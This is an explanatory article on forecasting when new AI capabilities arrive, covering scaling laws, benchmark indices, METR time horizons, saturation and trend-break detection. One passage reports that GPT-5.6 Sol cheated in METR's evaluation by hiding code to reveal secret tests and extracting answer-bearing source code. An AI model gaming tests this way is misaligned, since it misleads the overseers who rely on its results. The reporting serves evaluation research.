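# Forecasting when qualitatively new AI capabilities will arrive

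## What is being forecast, and why the date matters

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating when AI systems will be able to do things they cannot do yet. Developers, governments and independent research groups all produce such forecasts, mostly by tracking how well successive systems do on fixed tests and extending the trend. Much of this work concerns familiar improvements, such as fewer errors or lower prices. Qualitatively new abilities are harder to forecast. An ability is qualitatively new if no earlier AI system had it at a usable level and if it changes what people, or the system itself, can achieve. The first system able to break into a well-defended network unaided would meet this definition, but a chatbot that makes slightly fewer arithmetic errors than last year's would not.

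### Where a model's abilities come from

Each such system is built around a model. In today's AI, a model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input (a question, a picture) into an output. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. All of the model's abilities come from training, not from hand-written instructions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong.

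*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. With text, it learns to predict the next word. Post-training then refines the model. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. This needs no human judge when a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used across both stages, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, which lets researchers compare models.

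### What it takes to have an ability

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have no agreed definition of a capability, and that a model may lack one completely, have it in part, or have it robustly. A forecaster therefore has to decide which event counts as a capability's arrival.

A forecast can give the date when some model first succeeds at a task or the date when models succeed often enough to rely on, which can be a good deal later. Bengio and colleagues report that the most capable systems of the time succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks that take 25 minutes. Newer models have passed both figures. Moving from 50% to 80% success on two-hour tasks would require a roughly fivefold improvement, which would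 take about sixteen months at the pace Bengio and colleagues give, a doubling of task length every seven months. They think even 80% is probably less than many professional settings would require from a system working alone.

Which event to forecast depends on how the capability will be used. A firm that wants software to run unattended needs reliability. An attacker who can easily retry, and can tell when an attempt has worked, needs much less. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, fifty independent attempts have about a 92% chance of producing at least one.

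Some abilities appear that nobody was testing for. The standard example comes from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. Until then, getting a language model to do a task well usually meant retraining it on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put the examples into the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. The prompt might contain a few dozen English sentences with French translations, then one sentence without. GPT-3 continued the pattern without any change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% right with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with them. The higher score matched or beat those of models that other researchers had retrained for the task and tested under the same conditions.

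*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes this learning from the prompt as a property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion of GPT-3 in which participants found it remarkable that such an ability came merely from making the model and its training data bigger.

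"Nor anticipated" is a little too strong. GPT-2, a predecessor with 1.5 billion weights against GPT-3's 175 billion, had already shown the ability weakly (4% on one set of questions). Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that the ability would grow with size, and they trained GPT-3 to find out. People outside that group weren't measuring it, since the usual procedure retrained the model before scoring it. An ability that nobody is measuring can surprise nearly everyone even if it grows steadily. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, treats learning from the prompt as something that can develop gradually.

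### A smooth average and its uneven parts

All this would matter less if abilities followed from something that researchers can predict. One quantity they can predict rather well is the training loss, a number for how badly a model predicts its data. The lower the probability that a language model gave to the word that actually came next, the higher its loss. When developers increase the compute, the data and the number of weights together, in the right proportions, the loss falls along a regular curve, and researchers call that regularity a scaling law. In its simplest form it is a power law,

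L = a × C^(−b),

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of earlier training runs. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. If b were 0.05, to take a round value for illustration, ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase would lower what remained by 11% again. The line cannot go down for ever, because text has some unpredictability that no model can remove.

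*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a puzzle that is still unresolved. Scaling laws let a company calculate in advance the resources it needs to reach a given loss, which makes a very large investment less risky. But people want to buy, or have reason to fear, particular abilities, and these did not improve as predictably as loss. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights all scored under 30% on a multiple-choice test of language understanding, where guessing gives 25%. The version with 280 billion scored 60%.

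The two observations are compatible. Ganguli and colleagues compare them with the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day. Three-digit addition makes up a tiny share of the text that a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change enormously while average performance across all the text barely changes.

The evidence has limits. OpenAI reported no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion weights, so the addition results cannot show whether the ability jumped at some size in between or climbed steadily. Researchers call such a jump emergence, and they dispute how much of it comes from the model and how much from the scoring method. The models of 2022 also got most of their abilities from pretraining, whereas Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.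 In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still concluded that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge.

### The steps behind a date

Forecasters use tests because loss does not show them which abilities a model has. A claim such as "AI systems will be able to do this by 2028" rests on a chain of inferences. Someone measures test scores, fits a trend to them and finds the date at which the trend reaches a certain score. Someone then judges what score corresponds to a usable version of the ability, which gives a date for the ability itself, and someone bases a decision on that date. Each step can introduce a different kind of error.

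A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because it misinterpreted the task, or because its developer's safety training suppresses an ability it still has. Anwar and colleagues note that the score looks the same in each case. A model may also pass because the test questions were in its training data. Elicitation, the prompting and tooling that testers use to bring out what a model can do, makes scores even harder to interpret. For example, a model that can add will also multiply if the prompt explains the method in enough detail, and it is then hard to tell whether the model already had the ability or the prompt supplied it.

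The trend depends on which models and tests are included. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models pass nearly everything (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The source is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. Because tests saturate so quickly, a trend over many years has to combine several of them. The slope may also have changed over that time, though this is still disputed in 2026.

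*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an unusually plain example of turning a trend into a date. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale and finds that the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, had been rising by 0.55 units a year. Three more years at that rate would add 1.65 units and bring the frontier to about 4.4 by October 2028. The paper calls this extrapolation naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Progress could slow, or AI systems could speed up AI research. The date is quite sensitive to the rate. At 0.7 units a year, the frontier would reach 4.4 about eight months earlier, and at 0.4 it would take more than a year longer.

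But nobody has ever used a model that scores 4.4. The annual gain of 0.55 is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models of 2025, so the forecast amounts to three more steps of that size. Forecasters must judge separately what a model with that score could do. If they misjudge the score at which an ability becomes usable by 0.55, their date for that ability moves by a year. On a steeper curve, the same error moves the date by fewer months, but there are also fewer months before the ability arrives. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results often overstate practical usefulness, because real work is messier than test tasks. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote code that worked but still needed significant human effort before anyone could use it in a real project. Inadequate elicitation has the opposite effect, making results understate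 what a model can do, and forecasters have no general rule for estimating the net effect.

A forecast must also specify which event it dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Part of that gap comes from how the questions were framed, but a reader who confused the two dates would plan for an event about 70 years too early or too late.

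Deciding how to act on a forecast involves considerations that the forecast doesn't include. Two officials who accept the same date may act differently because they weigh the harms differently, or because only one of them can do anything useful. If the danger begins with the first system that has the ability, an official who waits for evidence of widespread use has chosen the wrong trigger for action, even if the forecast was good.

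### Time to prepare

The date matters because preparation is slow. Before a dangerous ability arrives, someone has to design a test for it, developers have to build safeguards and check that they work, and legislators have to agree on rules. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. A dated forecast is one of the few things that can ease this dilemma, because governments can use it to estimate roughly how long they can keep gathering evidence before they have to act.

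Some policies need more warning than others. Sarma and colleagues think policies for jobs and education can respond to effects that economists observe in the labour market. They tie security measures to the capability itself, because a dangerous capability can do damage long before it is in general use. Several developers do this with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger protections. Such a commitment is worth little if the protections are not ready when a model reaches the threshold.

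According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not generally sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and improving them may be critical within several months. In 2025, for example, several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They were able to release the models with additional safeguards only because such safeguards were available.

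A forecast that omits an ability is harder to correct than one that gets the date wrong. Suppose forecasters expect a dangerous ability in 2029 and it arrives in 2028. The early arrival may do harm because safeguards are only half finished. But a test for the ability already exists, and people can see its scores climbing faster than expected, so they have a fair chance of noticing the error while they can still correct it. If the forecast had omitted the ability, there would be no test and no scores to prompt anyone to look again. The Singapore document notes that developers often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment. In a mild example from Ganguli and colleagues, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

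Measuring models more often gives a more precise date for when an ability appeared, but only if the ability is already on the list of things to measure. Finding other abilities requires testing models with inputs that no benchmark contains. Ganguli and colleagues warned that this search gets harder as models grow, because larger models tend to be harder to characterise.

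## How capability is turned into a curve

A capability curve needs one number for each model, and the numbers have to mean the same thing from year to year. No single benchmark can supply them for long. MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge from 2020, is a typical example. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A plot of MMLU scores alone would suggest that progress nearly stopped in 2024. Researchers get round this either by estimating the difficulty of many tests from models' scores on them, or by using the time people take to do a task as the measure of its difficulty.

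### One scale from many tests

Anson Ho and colleagues, at the research institute Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, estimate difficulty from scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a steepness α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. One can read the score as the probability that the model gets a typical question right. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If the steepness is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The curve is steeper when the questions vary less in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to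 passing most.

Overlapping tests put old and new models on the same scale. Suppose tests A and B both have a steepness of 1, and an old model scores 50% on A while a new one scores 88%. The new model is then two units more capable. If it scores only 50% on B, then B is two units harder than A, and the old model should score about 12% on B, even though nobody ran it on that test. Real scores never fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since it would be only loosely tied to the rest. The calculation uses no release dates or figures for training compute, so the steady rise that appears when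 they plot capability against time was not built in.

The equation does not fix the scale. It uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Neither does doubling them all and halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. A different reference test would have given the same models different numbers. Because zero on this scale does not mean zero ability, it makes no sense to call GPT-5 1.66 times as capable as GPT-4. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor, but there is no reason to expect each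 unit to make an equal difference to what people can do with a model.

Ho and colleagues suggest two ways to make the units easier to understand. One is to count in familiar jumps, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though people have only a vague sense of how big such a jump is. The other is to convert capability into METR's time horizon, which the next part explains. Their formula, horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is capability, accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives about three hours for GPT-5. METR's own estimates were 138 minutes on its original set of tasks and 214 on a later one, so the conversion is roughly right, at least within the range of models used to fit it.

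Ho and colleagues knowingly simplify by giving each model a single number. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their equation accounts for about 81% of the variation in results. Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the image benchmark. Two models with the same index value can therefore differ a good deal in the ability a forecaster cares about.

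### Human time as the unit

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person with the relevant expertise. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed such people on a varied set of software and reasoning tasks. It then ran AI agents, models that can use tools and work through many steps unaided, on the same tasks. The time people took strongly predicted whether the agents succeeded. Agents nearly always completed the short tasks and failed more often as tasks got longer. METR's explanation is that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any one step.

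For each model, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This has the same form as the index equation, with log H as the capability and log t as the difficulty. Because t is a measured time, H has a natural unit. H refers to human working time, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for five hours. It also does not mean that the model can do everything a person can do in five hours.

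The required success rate makes a very large difference. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the whole curve. What follows from them is arithmetic, not a measurement:

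- Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. At 50% the odds are even and the logarithm is 0.
- Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so β = 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405 for each doubling of task length.
- Success at 95% means odds of 19 to 1, with a logarithm of 2.944. That lies 2.944 / 0.405 = 7.26 doublings below the 50% point.
- Halving 289 minutes 7.26 times leaves about 1.9 minutes.

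So a model with a horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success would have a horizon of about two minutes at 95% and, by the same calculation, about seven seconds at 99%.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made reliability his main objection in May 2026, when METR's result for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, caused alarm online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls a 50% success rate a low bar and points out that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. He is right about the data, and the arithmetic suggests that the shortfall at high success rates is large. But he accepts that METR's 80% curve has the same general shape as the 50% one, only much lower, so he disputes the level models have reached more than the existence of a trend. Measuring 95% is also difficult in practice, because even a perfect model would score below that if one task in fifteen were faulty.

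The two-minute figure also relies on an assumption that fails for tasks this short. METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty for the AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks. He found that difficulty for the AI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on 27-minute tasks should therefore do only slightly better on two-minute ones, so the formula's 95% horizon is unreliable. Fithian's curve also implies that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

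### The measured record

Epoch AI applies the index method to continually updated data and publishes the result, on a rescaled range, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) at about 142, and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The values shift by a point or so between editions of the index, so a one-point lead means little. The overall score also hides a difference between subjects. On Epoch's separate index for software engineering, Astra scores 164, below Fable 5.1's 167.

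The frontier rose about 40 points in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra, or between 11 and 12 points a year. Epoch estimates a faster rate since late 2024, 14 points a year. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Anthropic's version, the AECI, adds internal benchmarks and has its own scale, so its points aren't comparable with Epoch's.

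METR's series measures capability in a natural unit, time, and its confidence intervals show how imprecise each estimate is. In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the results. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
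|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The models were the same, and the changes come mostly from the new tasks and from random variation between runs. Older models moved down and newer ones moved up, so the trend got steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the original tasks to 131 on the new ones, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, though METR reused the old values for the earliest models instead of rerunning them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and regards the set as an improvement. In March 2026 it also corrected its statistical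 modelling, which lowered the values of recent models by up to a fifth, so the last rows of the table are probably somewhat high.

Fithian's result is another reason to be careful with the doubling times. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the frontier time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes to an hour, passing through the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. Some of the measured growth in those years therefore probably came from small gains in ability that produced large gains in horizon.

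The next results went beyond what the tasks could measure well. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the specific number literally. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours", and it warns in its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

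### When the tests run out

Once a test is saturated, it no longer helps the index to place the models that score near 100%. In the index equation, with a steepness of 1, a model five units above a test's difficulty scores 99.3% and a model six units above it scores 99.8%. A couple of mismarked questions would hide that difference, so the index then depends on newer, harder tests.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch, went from launch to saturation in 14 months. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors in FrontierMath in June 2026 and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections alone can hardly account for such a large rise.

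Ho and colleagues noticed in 2025 that their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. When every model scores close to zero, we can tell that a test is hard but not how hard. The speed of the rise also depends on the test's steepness. If capability grew at the 0.55 units a year that they measured, it would have gained about 0.64 units in 14 months. For that gain to raise the Tier 4 score from 5% to 97.6%, the test would need a steepness of roughly ten, compared with one for WinoGrande. This figure comes from simple arithmetic that ignores the change of problems. A steep test can go from too hard to be informative to too easy within a year, even if progress is no faster than usual.

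METR's method saturates in another way. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter tasks and longer ones that the model usually fails. When the model solves most of the longest tasks too, the data give a lower bound on its horizon but only a very weak upper bound, so the interval extends much further upwards, as it did for Opus 4.6. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an early estimate for that model from about 14.5 hours to roughly 8 or 20.

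Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. Lee points out that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to give up their jobs to take part. If METR estimates that a task takes 20 hours and it really takes 10, every model that solves it gets credit for a 20-hour task.

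The estimate can also be distorted by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In June 2026, *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some runs, the OpenAI model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the horizon at about 11 hours under one way of scoring such runs and more than 270 hours under another. Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the estimate and counting it as a success raises it, especially on long tasks, where there are few other results to balance it. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and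 a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

Neither scoring rule is obviously right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, and scoring the attempt as a failure would then understate its ability. Finding the exploit may also have taken considerable skill, though not the skill the task was meant to test. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts can affect how often models cheat, so the rate of cheating doesn't depend only on the model.

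METR responded to these problems on 20 November 2026 with a new round of tests, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a capability index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. Capability indices can include tasks that nobody has timed, because researchers can infer the tasks' difficulty from the models' results. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse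 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The contrast is consistent with what developers can train for. Tasks that a computer can mark suit both reinforcement learning and benchmarks, so training and measurement favour the same abilities. Abilities that are harder to mark will therefore tend to lag behind a curve built from such tests.

### Benchmark horizons and real work

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 essay by the writer Ramez Naam, compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released on AI agents in their own research work. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. He adds that OpenAI's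 real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply.

Naam estimated the benchmark horizons in those ratios from ECI scores rather than measuring them. He used a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, which gives horizons of roughly six to nine hours. The gap is also large when the horizon is measured. The chart Naam reproduces shows a measured 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

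METR had expected part of the gap. Its task times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who already knows the field can be much faster, up to ten times as fast according to Naam. An OpenAI researcher estimating how long a job would take is presumably thinking of a colleague who knows the code. METR could therefore count the same work as two and a half hours and OpenAI as fifteen minutes. Even if specialists are ten times as fast, a gap of about three to four times would remain. If they are only three times as fast, the remaining gap would be larger.

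Another part probably comes from the standard of success. A benchmark usually accepts code that passes automatic tests, whereas code written for a colleague has to be good enough that they are willing to use it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) cites a METR note whose title states that many code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, would not be merged into the main version of the software. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's staff similarly complain that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest ECI scores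 of any model.

Naam makes a strong case that a horizon measured on METR's tasks is not a good estimate of how long a job an agent can be expected to complete in a real organisation. His claim about growth is harder to assess. Google's chart covers a single period and so can't show growth, which means the claim depends on OpenAI's data alone.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own, grouped by estimated human time. From March to October 2026, it rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups, METR's formula converts these shares into rough horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes to about 133, doubling every five months, which is not far from the benchmark pace. The 80% horizon rises only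 from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates rest on only two groups of tasks, and the 80% horizons are far below the task lengths used to calculate them. Still, they suggest that "much slower" may be true of reliable performance on short tasks but not of the success rate on long ones.

The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, so the average will move if researchers delegate more of one kind and less of the other. iXBT reports that OpenAI warns of this problem, since staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The success rates understate the improvement if staff now give agents harder jobs of the same nominal length, and overstate it if staff have learnt to send them mainly the jobs they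 do well. METR avoids the problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than real ones. A company could get closer to an answer by keeping a fixed sample of its own past assignments, without tidying them up, and running each new model on it.

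## Telling a change of pace from noise

Forecasters who extend a capability curve to a future date usually assume that its slope will stay the same, so they need to know whether it has already changed. If the frontier starts improving twice as fast, progress that would have taken three years takes eighteen months. A forecaster who misses the change will expect new abilities later than they arrive, and one who mistakes a single strong model for a change of pace will expect them too early. In 2026 the debate was mostly about Anthropic, whose models seemed to be improving about twice as fast as before, while Epoch's public index showed no such change for the frontier as a whole.

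### Fitting two lines instead of one

The usual method replaces the single trend line with two lines that meet at a breakpoint. If y is the frontier's score at time t, and τ is the date of the break, then

y(t) = a + s₁ × t before the break, and

y(t) = a + s₁ × τ + s₂ × (t − τ) after it.

Here a is a starting value, s₁ is the old slope and s₂ is the new one. A computer looks for the values that bring the two lines closest to the actual scores. The slope ratio, s₂ / s₁, measures the change of pace. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled.

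The ratio of the two slopes is easier to interpret than the scores. A capability index has an arbitrary zero and unit, but both slopes use the same unit, so it cancels. It is therefore reasonable to compare a ratio from Epoch's index with one from Anthropic's AECI, even though points on the two indexes aren't comparable. Reading the ratio as a change of pace assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. If the newest benchmarks stretch the upper end, the curve will bend even if developers keep improving their models at the same rate. Fithian found this kind of unevenness in METR's tasks, which hardly get harder for an AI between 2 and 30 minutes.

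*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits two lines to its index, and the best fit puts the break between them in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. The paper compares this with METR's original time-horizon study, where the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75.

They attribute the speed-up to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the fitted break comes several months before reasoning models became common, so either its date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

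Epoch AI got nearly the same result from data running to December 2025. The best score on its capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This gives some reassurance that the result holds with another year of models, but little beyond that, because the index uses the same method and many of the same scores.

Epoch's index shows no clear further change in 2026. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the frontier rose by about 15 points a year, close to Epoch's rate since late 2024. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, Astra should have scored about 178 instead of 166. A doubling would therefore be easy enough to see, though an increase of 10 or 20 percent in the pace would be hard to see.

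### Why a few models can mislead

Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, because a single line is the case where the ratio of the slopes is 1. So a better fit doesn't show by itself that anything has changed. Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data makes a misleading fit more likely. Scores scatter around any trend, and a long enough series will usually contain some date after which the next few models happen to score above the trend. A computer that searches every possible date will find it, and a person who looks at the chart and draws the break just before an impressive model is doing the same search by eye.

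Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method detects an acceleration by generating artificial benchmark scores for a world in which capabilities suddenly started to grow two, four or eight times as fast. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all models sped up. Larger accelerations took about as long to detect, but raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

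They then generated scores with no acceleration. The method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

A false-alarm rate that high makes a detection weaker evidence of a real change. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in five chance that the pace has doubled, and the method would catch nine out of ten real doublings. After an alarm, the chance of a real doubling rises to only about 37%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for investigation by other means. Their own April 2024 break falls just short of the twofold threshold they use for a detection, though the time-horizon data give it some support.

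The newest model's score has the most influence on the new slope, but it is often the least certain. The model usually has results on fewer benchmarks than older models, and its score depends mostly on a few very hard ones whose difficulty is still uncertain.

An error in a model's score distorts the new slope less as more time passes after the break. If the last model's score is 2 points too high and the new segment is two months long, the new slope is too steep by 12 points a year. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 14 points a year, so this error would nearly double the apparent pace. After a full year, the same error would add only 2 points a year. Waiting therefore helps a great deal, but the people who most need to know about an acceleration can't wait a year.

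### One model ahead of the line

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, had all of these problems at once. In its system card, the technical document a developer publishes with a model, Anthropic analyzed where Mythos Preview fell on the AECI trend. Anthropic can use the AECI to score models that nobody outside the company has tested. The earlier models lay close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview was clearly above it.

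Anthropic tried more than one breakpoint, and the estimated speedup depended heavily on which one it used. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The same model accounted for the steep new slope in both cases.

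A simplified calculation shows why the range is so wide. Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, gives the old trend as 13.6 points a year, fitted to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, and puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line. Suppose the new segment starts on the old line and ends at Mythos Preview, T years later. Its slope is then 13.6 + 5.8 / T, and

slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T).

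- If the late segment is two months long, T is 1/6 and the ratio is about 3.6.
- If it is four months long, the ratio is about 2.3.
- If it is eight months long, the ratio is about 1.6.
- If it is a year long, the ratio is about 1.4.

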